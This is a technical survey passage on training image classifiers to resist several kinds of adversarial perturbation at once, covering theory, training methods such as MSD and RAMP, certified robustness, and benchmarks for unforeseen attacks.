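The theorem therefore does not rule out a broadly robust image classifier, but it also doesn't show that current training methods can find one. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, training one model on several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate model for each attack, a much milder trade-off than the one in the theorem.

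### Guarantees that extend from two norms to all of them

By contrast, Croce and Hein (2019) showed in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* that certified robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes can extend to every norm between them. Their method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and behaves as a linear classifier within each.

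Suppose that no ℓ1 change of size ε₁ and no ℓ∞ change of size ε∞ alters a linear classifier's decision. Both perturbation sets then lie on the same side of a flat decision boundary, and so does their convex hull. The hull contains all ℓp changes up to the size

ε_p = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − a + a^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. If ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the formula for ℓ2 reduces to √(ε₁ε∞). With ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, for example, the classifier is safe against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.316. On MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, the union of the two sets without the rest of the hull would guarantee safety only up to about 0.105.

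The hull also contains every mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes, so the guarantee covers affine attacks that combine them. For a deep network, the guarantee holds only if both perturbation sets fit inside the linear region around the input. Croce and Hein therefore added a training penalty that pushes the decision boundary and the edges of the linear region away from the training images in both norms.

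On MNIST, they certified 79.2% of the images they tested against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10 they certified 35.4%, while no other training method they compared let them certify more than 2%. But their CIFAR-10 network classified only 53% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 77% for ordinary training. The budgets were also small: 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, between a sixth and a quarter of the customary values.

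Croce and Hein's result is compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's theorem because it shows what follows once a model resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes, whereas the theorem describes a task on which no model can resist both. Croce and Hein's result also lends some support to Jiang and Singh's view that a defender mainly has to reconcile these two norms. Its guarantee does not cover rotations and other spatial changes.

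### What a learner must know about the attack

Even if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm still has to find it from a limited number of examples. Learning theorists study this problem using the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, in which they work out how many random examples an algorithm needs before its error is very likely to be close to the lowest attainable. For ordinary learning, that number depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of predictors can label in every possible way.

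In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied robust learning when the learner does not know the perturbation set, the changes the attacker may make. They had already shown that a finite VC dimension is enough when the learner knows this set. In the new setting, the learner can only consult a perfect attack oracle, which takes a predictor and a labelled example and either returns a successful attack or confirms that none exists.

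Montasser and colleagues' simplest algorithm resembles adversarial training. It goes through the training examples, asks the oracle to attack the current predictor on each, and updates the predictor whenever an attack succeeds. It stops when no attack succeeds in a full pass. This works if the class of predictors has a finite Littlestone dimension. That dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that labels examples one at a time and learns the correct label after each guess. They also prove that every algorithm needs this condition.

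Requiring a finite Littlestone dimension can be much stricter than requiring a finite VC dimension. For example, predictors that label a number positive if it lies below some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, however many cutoffs are possible. Their Littlestone dimension is log₂ n for n possible cutoffs, or about 20 for a million, and it is infinite if the cutoff can be any real number. For this class, the number of oracle calls must grow in proportion to the Littlestone dimension even if the learner already knows the distribution of unaltered examples perfectly, because that knowledge cannot replace information about the attack.

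Defending against several attacks creates no new difficulty in this theory. A learner with a perfect oracle for each perturbation set can query them in turn, which gives it a perfect oracle for the union. But in general the theory guarantees only that the learner comes close to the lowest robust error achievable in its class. On Tramèr and Boneh's task, the lowest achievable average error is 1/2, so a learner that met this guarantee would still be useless.

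Perfect oracles are also unrealistic, because attacks such as PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. For an imperfect attacker that does not change over time, Montasser and colleagues assume that some predictor in the class resists it completely. They guarantee robustness only to that attacker, so a stronger attack using the same perturbation set may still succeed.

They obtain a broader guarantee for a defender who keeps updating the model. The total number of successful attacks then never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, even if the attacker changes methods. This supports planning for updates, but it assumes that the class contains a fully robust predictor and that the defender learns the correct label after each attack.

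More recent work suggests that robust learning need not require many more examples than ordinary learning. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case over data distributions and perturbation sets, both need the same number of examples up to a constant factor. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reaches a linear rate with bagging, which combines predictors trained on random samples of the data. Because both results concern only the number of examples, they do not imply that the best robust error is low, or that anyone can train a large network to reach it with a reasonable amount of computation.

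### Theories of why adversarial examples exist

Whether the conflict comes from the data or from the way networks process them depends partly on why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that small changes can reverse, like the weak values in Tramèr and Boneh's task. As evidence, they trained networks on attacked images labelled with the wrong class the attacker had chosen, and the networks still learned to classify unaltered images correctly.

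Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features must overlap. Activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 changes the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although each contributes only 0.005.

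Gorton and Lewis tested this idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

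The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust models, which suggests less superposition. But reconstruction accuracy is only a proxy for superposition, and no known method can change superposition directly in a real network to test whether robustness changes as a result. The account also assumes that networks represent features as directions in activation space.

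If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, a network with less interference might resist several attacks better at once, and much of the apparent conflict would come from the model. These experiments cannot confirm that because they used only ℓ2 attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Tramèr and Boneh's task supports the claim that it is not necessary, because a classifier that adds up the weak values has no hidden layer, and therefore no superposition, but still fails under a small ℓ∞ attack.

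Huang's *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) offers a more general framework. It defines φ(x) as the smallest permitted change that takes an input x to the decision boundary, so the inputs vulnerable at budget δ are those with φ(x) ≤ δ. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and that φ is finite and does not change too abruptly between neighbouring inputs. The framework separates whether vulnerable inputs exist from whether a particular attack can reach the boundary with the information available to it. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem concerns only existence, and gradient masking affects only whether an attack reaches the boundary.

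## Training one model against several known attacks

The usual measure of a model's robustness to several attacks on real images is union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 60 of 100 images under an ℓ∞ attack, 65 under an ℓ2 attack and 58 under an ℓ1 attack. At most 58 images can be classified correctly under all three. The number could be as low as 0, because the attacks cause 40, 35 and 42 failures, a total of 117, which is enough for every image to fail at least once. To find the union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks, an evaluator has to check which images fail under each one.

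Tramèr and Boneh found that on most images their models resisted either all of the attacks or none of them, and they suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly. Union accuracy therefore tends to be close to the accuracy under the most damaging single attack.

### Average and worst-case training

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two extensions of adversarial training. Both run a separate attack Aᵢ for each of the n perturbation sets on every training image. Average training uses the mean of the resulting losses, and worst-case training uses only the largest:

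L_avg = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(Aᵢ(x)), y)

L_max = maxᵢ L(f(Aᵢ(x)), y)

If three attacks on a picture produce losses of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4, average training minimizes their mean, 0.9, while worst-case training minimizes only the largest, 2.0. Training time for both methods grows in proportion to the number of attacks, so training against three norms takes about three times as long as training against one.

They also needed a faster ℓ1 attack. Under an ℓ1 limit, the step that raises the loss fastest puts the whole change into the one pixel with the largest gradient, so PGD alters only one pixel at a time. Their replacement, sparse ℓ1 descent, changes every pixel whose gradient is at or above a chosen percentile P_q:

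eᵢ = sign(gᵢ) if |gᵢ| ≥ P_q(|g|), and 0 otherwise

r ← Π( r + γ · e/‖e‖₁ )

Here g is the gradient, r the change so far, γ the step size and Π the projection back into the perturbation set. The attack also skips pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot move further in the useful direction.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide ResNet against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Training on ℓ∞ attacks alone gave a union accuracy of 16.4%, and training on ℓ1 attacks alone gave 53.1%. Average training reached 59.4% and worst-case training 61.1%. Without a trade-off, one model could match each single-attack model on the attack it was trained against, and its union accuracy could be as high as 66.2%, the lower of those two models' accuracies. The trade-off therefore lowered union accuracy by about 5 points. On MNIST, with ℓ∞ changes and rotations,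 union accuracy was 83.8% against a possible 91.4%. Both losses are within the usual range of 5 to 10 points.

Some of that loss of accuracy looks avoidable. When someone rotates or shifts a CIFAR-10 picture, black pixels fill the gaps at its edges. A simple program could send pictures with these black pixels to a model trained on rotations and all others to a model trained on ℓ∞ attacks, which would achieve the best possible average accuracy. Adversarial training did not produce a model that accurate. The models trained on two attacks also classified all of their training data correctly, which led Tramèr and Boneh to suspect that the models were memorizing pictures because they failed to learn features robust to both attacks.

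The worst result was on MNIST with all three norms, at radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. Models trained separately against each attack resisted it well, but the jointly trained model was only 52% accurate under attacks that do not use gradients, partly because joint training had masked the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks relied on.

### Multi steepest descent

Maini and colleagues replaced the separate attacks with a single search, called multi steepest descent (MSD), which chooses among the norms at every step:

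1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current change δᵗ.
2. For each norm p, find the step of size at most α_p that raises the loss fastest: v_p = argmax of v·∇L over ‖v‖_p ≤ α_p.
3. Add this step and project the result back into that norm's perturbation set: δ_p = Π_p(δᵗ + v_p).
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss: δᵗ⁺¹ = argmax over δ_p of L(f(x + δ_p), y).
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then train on the final picture.

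The search can begin with ℓ∞ steps and switch to ℓ1 steps when these become more damaging. If training favours one norm too much, the developer can adjust the step sizes α_p. The method takes less computation than three separate attacks because all the candidates start from the same δᵗ and share one gradient, although the network still has to evaluate each candidate. Maini and colleagues say it has the same computational complexity as ordinary adversarial training.

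A ResNet-18 trained with MSD on CIFAR-10, at radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-case training. On MNIST, a small convolutional network trained with MSD at the radii used by Tramèr and Boneh reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for worst-case training and 34.9% for average training. Of the two older methods, average training did better on CIFAR-10 and worst-case training did better on MNIST.

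MSD was also much easier to tune. On MNIST, MSD exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of the training configurations searched, whereas worst-case training exceeded 40% in only 10% of them. This supports Maini and colleagues' view that poor optimization caused part of the trade-off. They tested on only 1,000 images per dataset, but MSD's 12-point lead over worst-case training on CIFAR-10 is too large to be sampling noise.

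### Random attacks and quick fine-tuning

Another way to save computation is to pick one attack at random at each training step:

L_rand = L(f(A_p(x)), y), with p drawn at random

If every attack is equally likely, the expected value of this loss equals the average-training loss, so the method approximates average training with about as much computation as training against a single attack. Madaan and colleagues used it with all three norms in 2021. Croce and Hein's *extreme norm adversarial training* (E-AT, 2022) samples only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. It relies on their earlier result that, for a linear classifier, robustness to these two norms extends to the norms between them.

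According to Jiang and Singh, E-AT can also fine-tune a model that is already robust to one norm by training it briefly on another, so an ℓ∞-robust model that took weeks to train doesn't have to be retrained from scratch. But when they fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust model on ℓ1 attacks, it lost substantial ℓ∞ robustness after a single epoch, or pass through the training data. Fine-tuning with E-AT also caused a significant loss.

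### RAMP

Jiang and Singh designed RAMP to limit this forgetting. It picks the two norms whose perturbation sets have the largest volumes, which at the usual CIFAR-10 radii are ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and attacks each image in both. Its loss has two parts:

L = L_max + λ · L_KL

L_max is the worst-case loss over the two attacks. L_KL is a penalty for giving different answers to the two attacked versions of a picture:

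L_KL = (1/n_c) Σᵢ Σⱼ p_q(i, j) · ln( p_q(i, j) / p_r(i, j) )

Here p_q(i, j) is the probability that the model assigns to class j for picture i under the attack it already resists, and p_r(i, j) is the probability under the other attack. Suppose a picture of a cat gets probabilities of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog under the ℓ∞ attack, but 0.4 and 0.6 under the ℓ1 attack. The penalty is 0.8 · ln 2 + 0.2 · ln(1/3), or about 0.33, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were identical. The sum covers only the n_c pictures that the model classifies correctly under the first attack, so the penalty does not encourage the model to copy wrong answers.

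When training from scratch, RAMP also borrows from ordinary training on unaltered images. In each epoch it computes one set of weight changes from ordinary training, gₙ, and another from adversarial training, gₐ, then compares them layer by layer. If they point in broadly the same direction, it keeps part of the ordinary change:

g_p = cos(gₙ, gₐ) · gₙ if the cosine is positive, and 0 otherwise

new weights = old weights + β · g_p + (1 − β) · gₐ, with β = 0.5

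Jiang and Singh call this gradient projection. It added about 6 seconds to a 78-second epoch of ordinary adversarial training on a ResNet-18. It raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 from 47.4% to 48.3% without reducing accuracy on unaltered images.

### Comparing the methods at the same radii

Jiang and Singh compare their results with those Croce and Hein obtained for the older methods. All models are ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs.

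| Training method | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Random, three norms | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Worst-case | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

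MSD's large lead over worst-case training disappeared in Croce and Hein's experiment. Worst-case training scored 44.0%, compared with 34.9% in Maini and colleagues' experiment, although the radii were almost the same. The most likely explanation is that Croce and Hein carried out the training better, since Maini and colleagues had found it very sensitive to its settings.

RAMP's advantage in union accuracy is also small. Its best score is 0.6 points above that of worst-case training, and each method's results varied by about that much between runs. RAMP's main benefits are better accuracy on unaltered images and faster training. On one Nvidia A100, an epoch took 78 seconds with E-AT, 157 with RAMP and 219 with worst-case training.

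A ResNet-18 that Jiang and Singh trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, with gradient projection, classified 48.3% of images correctly under those attacks. A jointly trained model could have a higher union accuracy only if it also classified more images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks. At the radii in the table, then, conflict between the norms lowers union accuracy by at most about 4 points, and most of the remaining errors would occur even if the model had to resist only ℓ∞ changes.

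Larger models score higher. Jiang and Singh's best CIFAR-10 result is 53.3%, from fine-tuning a WideResNet-70-16 that others had trained on ℓ∞ attacks with additional data. E-AT reached 51.6% with the same network. On ImageNet, with a small image transformer and radii of 4/255, 2 and 255 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for E-AT, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 66.0% compared with 68.4%. RAMP's single epoch of fine-tuning took about 23 hours on one chip, and E-AT's took 11.

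### Combining models along a path

Wang, Li and Hero (2024), in *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-ℓp Attacks*, doubt that one model has enough capacity to resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks well. They train a model on ℓ∞ attacks, make a copy and fine-tune it on ℓ1 attacks for ten epochs. They then look for a curve through the space of possible weights that connects the two:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² θ₂

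θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two trained models, and t runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the control point θ so that models at random positions on the curve resist both attacks. The developer can then deploy the best model on the curve or average the outputs of several. Fine-tuning the second model instead of training it from scratch reduces the computation time by about 36%.

On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer ResNet and radii of 8/255, 1 and 12, one model from the curve had a union accuracy of 41.9%, compared with 41.1% for E-AT and 38.4% for MSD. Averaging the outputs of five models raised this to 51.4%, but comparing that result with E-AT and MSD isn't quite fair because five models need about five times as much computation per image. Wang and colleagues measured union accuracy with PGD alone. Under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, the five models together scored 49.3% against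 ℓ∞ changes, so their union accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than that.

One baseline in the reported results also looks wrong. The model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks has a reported union accuracy of 21.9% but a reported accuracy of 16.6% under ℓ1 PGD. A union score can never exceed the lowest individual score from the same tests.

### How the radii change the results

The radii can affect union accuracy more than the training method does. Jiang and Singh trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ radii, keeping the ℓ2 radius at 0.5 and the ℓ1 radius at 12.

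| ℓ∞ radius | E-AT, union | RAMP, union | RAMP, ℓ∞ only | RAMP, ℓ1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 73.3 | 59.1 |
| 4/255 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| 8/255 | 42.4 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| 12/255 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 38.9 |
| 16/255 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 32.6 |

RAMP's union accuracy falls from 59.1% to 25.0% as the ℓ∞ radius grows, while its lead over E-AT never exceeds 6.3 points. The radius also changes which attack determines the score. At 2/255, union accuracy equals accuracy under the ℓ1 attack, and at 16/255 it depends almost entirely on the ℓ∞ attack. A developer can therefore make a model look much more robust by choosing a small radius for the norm in which it is weakest.

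The gap between the methods also depends on the radii. With an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, worst-case training beats E-AT by only 1 point. When Jiang and Singh returned the ℓ∞ radius to 8/255 and raised the ℓ2 radius to 1.5, the gap grew to 10 points, with worst-case training at 35.6% and E-AT at 25.5%. The ℓ2 attack is then the most damaging of the three, and E-AT never trains on it. RAMP, which switched its training pair to ℓ2 and ℓ∞, scored 37.1%.

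RAMP, worst-case training and E-AT ranked in the same order throughout these tests, apart from near-ties between the first two. Other rankings have changed between experiments. MSD beat E-AT by 1.5 points in Croce and Hein's experiments, which used an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but lost to it by 2.7 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used a radius of 1. The networks and test attacks also differed, so the radius may not be the only reason for the reversal.

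Scores measured at different attack radii are not directly comparable. RAMP's ResNet-18 scores 59.1% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, higher than the 53.3% that the far larger WideResNet-70-16 scores at 8/255, but the ResNet-18 faced a much weaker attack. ImageNet results have the same problem, since Jiang and Singh use an ℓ1 radius of 255, more than six times the budget of 40 that Scionis and colleagues give as customary.

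### Results from 2026

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, report higher union accuracies than RAMP at two of these sets of radii. Their method adds a penalty to existing adversarial training, based on the idea that strongly correlated weights make a network generalize worse to new attacked images. Because measuring these correlations directly would be expensive, S2O estimates them from the network's activations:

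∇J_new = ∇J_adv + α ( ∇‖A_x‖² + ∇‖A_x′‖² )

J_adv is the original training loss. A_x is a matrix computed from the activations on unaltered images, A_x′ is the corresponding matrix for attacked images, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To save time, Jin and colleagues apply the penalty only to the last layer. When they trained a ResNet-18 against a single norm, the penalty increased the time per epoch by about 20%, from 309 to 368 seconds.

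They combined S2O with RAMP on a ResNet-18 and tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

| Radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | E-AT | Worst-case | RAMP | RAMP with S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 37.1 | 37.5 |

Jin and colleagues call these results state of the art, but the gains over RAMP are only 0.8 and 0.4 points, and they do not report how much the scores vary between runs. In Jiang and Singh's tests at the usual radii, RAMP's union accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the second gain in particular could be due to chance. Jin and colleagues also do not give a union accuracy at the usual radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, so their results cannot be compared directly with most earlier work.

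The theory behind S2O gives little reason to expect better union accuracy, because it provides an upper bound on a model's error on new images under ℓ2 attacks and does not address the conflict between norms. S2O's benefits for single-norm training are more consistent, though usually small. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic images, S2O raised accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 from 61.0% to 61.4%. In one WideResNet test, however, it lowered robust accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9%.

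### Certified training for several norms

Certified training aims for provable robustness. One common technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and computes the resulting ranges through the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no permitted change to the image can alter the network's answer.

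Interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between values, so its ranges quickly become too wide. If a lies in a range of width 0.2, for example, interval arithmetic gives a − a a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the result is always zero. Certified training therefore adds a loss term that rewards tight bounds. A model may still be robust on many images where the proof fails, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

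*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) extends this approach to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with a set of methods called CURE. Three of them, CURE-Joint, CURE-Max and CURE-Random, usually gave higher certified union accuracy than certified training on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes alone. Two others, one for training from scratch and one for fine-tuning, add gradient projection and bound alignment. These two improved union accuracy over other multi-norm methods by 20% on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10.

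The same work reports better certified robustness to geometric changes than single-norm training provides. But rotations and patches require separate proofs, and a proof for three norms does not automatically cover mixed attacks or changes beyond the chosen radii.

### What a certificate tells its user

Even a correct proof may give less protection than its users expect. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people misunderstand what a certificate measures. A certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, whether or not its original classification is correct, but researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

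Their argument is easiest to follow with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The certified ℓ2 radius is

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, E₀ a lower bound on the share of copies that receive the most common answer, E₁ an upper bound on the share that receive the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, E₀ = 0.9 and E₁ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The correct answer does not appear anywhere in the formula.

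Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with an expectation of 0.75. With two classes and σ = 0.5, every input would receive a certified radius of about 0.34, although the classifier is useless.

An attacked input can receive a certificate for the same reason. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign enough that the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign. If the altered picture lies well inside the region for speed-limit signs, it will receive a certificate for the wrong label. The certificate then guarantees only that a further small change will not restore the right one. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that attacked pictures may tend to have smaller certificates, but they know of no theory that would make this tendency a reliable test for attacks.

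Certified accuracy can still serve as a research measure despite their criticism, because researchers know the correct labels and can count a certificate only when the answer is right. The guarantee holds if the model classified the original picture correctly and the attacker cannot exceed the certified radius. A deployed system, however, doesn't have the correct label or any sign of whether someone has already altered the input.

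Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. A certificate guarantees that there are no adversarial examples within a certain distance of the current input, so an attacker can skip that region and search beyond it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction would not stop an attacker who has the weights, because they can run the model and compute the certificates themselves.

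## Attacks that were absent from training

A model that resists every attack used in its training may still fail against one its developer did not anticipate. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, describe this problem with two sets of attacks. K contains every attack that may occur after deployment, and K_learner contains those the defender can use in training. If the sets are equal, the defender has full knowledge, as in union training against several known norms. A defender who knows only some members of K has partial knowledge. A defender who trains on faint pixel noise and then faces patches has no knowledge of the attacks that actually occur. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classifiers, because attackers can use the known attacks as well as new ones.

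### The unforeseen attack robustness score

Low accuracy under an unseen attack is hard to interpret, because the attack may be so strong that no model could resist it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore compared each model with one trained on the attack in question. Their score, unforeseen attack robustness (UAR), is

UAR(A, M) = 100 · Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

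Acc is the accuracy of model M under attack A at strength εₖ, and ATA is the accuracy that adversarial training on A achieves at that strength. The sums run over six strengths. If a model's six accuracies add up to 210 and those of adversarial training add up to 390, its UAR is about 54. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one whose developer knew the attack in advance. Its accuracy may still be low, since adversarial training may also do badly against a strong attack.

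Testing over too narrow a range of attack strengths can reverse the ranking of two defences, according to OpenAI's announcement of the score (2019). To choose the range, researchers first find the largest one over which people can still recognize the images, then calibrate it against adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues started with a small distortion and doubled it until a model trained against the attack fell below 40% accuracy.

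"Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries" evaluates 48 models against eight attacks. Three are the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and the other five warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or striped Gabor noise. The paper's overall score averages UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness) over the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the norms defenders most often train on.

On 100 classes from ImageNet, ℓ2 training raised this average from 14.0 to 50.7. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. For each single attack, at least one model achieved a UAR above 80, so ℓ2 training left a large gap. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, raised the average of a standard ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images.

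Training against a stronger version of one attack could also reduce robustness to others. As Kang and colleagues increased the ℓ∞ training budget to 4 brightness levels, both the ℓ∞ score and the average over the six other attacks rose. From 8 levels upwards, the ℓ∞ score kept rising but the average fell. Testing only ℓ∞ attacks would have missed this decline.

### ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues greatly expanded the benchmark in a 2023 version of the same paper. Their collection, ImageNet-UA, contains 19 attacks outside the ℓp family, 18 of them new. Each is a function that produces the altered picture from the original and a list of adjustable values:

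x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

In the snow attack, for example, δ sets the intensity of each snowflake. The attacker has full access to the model's gradients and uses PGD to find the most damaging δ. In one comparison, accuracy was 74.1% when researchers tried 1,000 random settings per picture, but 7.2% when they used gradients. A model that copes with ordinary snow may therefore still fail when an attacker optimizes the snowflakes' intensity.

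The main test uses eight core attacks. Elastic warps the picture, Pixel makes it blocky and JPEG changes its compressed form. Wood overlays rings, Snow overlays flakes, Gabor overlays noise and Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons. Glitch shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars. The score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over these eight attacks at medium strength. Unlike UAR, it is not divided by the accuracy of a model trained on the attack. Defenders may not train on any of the eight, but they can tune their methods on the other eleven attacks.

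People could still recognize most of the attacked pictures, and did far better than models. The majority vote of four raters was correct for 95.4% of unaltered pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones, but only 80.2% of those attacked with Glitch.

| Model | No attack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
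| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 (5) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-base, trained on ℓ∞ (4/255) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Robustness to ℓp attacks and robustness to unseen attacks are correlated but distinct. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely under the ℓ∞ attack, yet its UA2 is higher than that of either adversarially trained ResNet-50. As in the 2019 experiments, ℓ2 training protected the ResNet-50 better than ℓ∞ training did.

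DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images, has the highest UA2, but this score may overstate its robustness. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced ordinary PGD with two attacks from AutoAttack, the model's ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0%. The eight core attacks also use ordinary PGD, so a better search for adversarial inputs might lower its UA2 too.

UA2 is also much more lenient than union accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 attacks scores 13.9% on average but only 0.3% under Kaleidoscope, so its union accuracy over the eight attacks cannot exceed 0.3%.

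Some training methods helped more than training on a single norm did. PixMix blends training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals, and adding it to ℓ∞ training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. A method that Madaan and colleagues designed for the union of three norms reached 51.1%, compared with 45.8% for the best model trained on one norm without extra data. Training on several norms can therefore give some protection against attacks outside the ℓp family.

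### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench uses nine kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, each at 20 strengths, for 180 attacks in all, and measures average and worst-case performance separately. The nine are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, two attacks on the JPEG encoding, two that displace pixels (Elastic and StAdv), one that shifts colours (ReColor), and one limited by a measure of perceptual distance.

Dai and colleagues compare a model's accuracy under each attack P, acc(P), with acc\*(P), the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. The two scores are

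CR_avg = 100 · mean over P of acc(P) / acc\*(P)

CR_worst = 100 · min over P of acc(P) / acc\*(P)

CR stands for competitiveness ratio. None of the 16 existing models scored had trained on all the attacks in the test. The highest average score was 67.76, for Madaan and colleagues' method with additional training data. The highest worst-case score was 3.30. Since acc\* cannot exceed 100%, that model's accuracy under its worst attack was at most 3.3%, well below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

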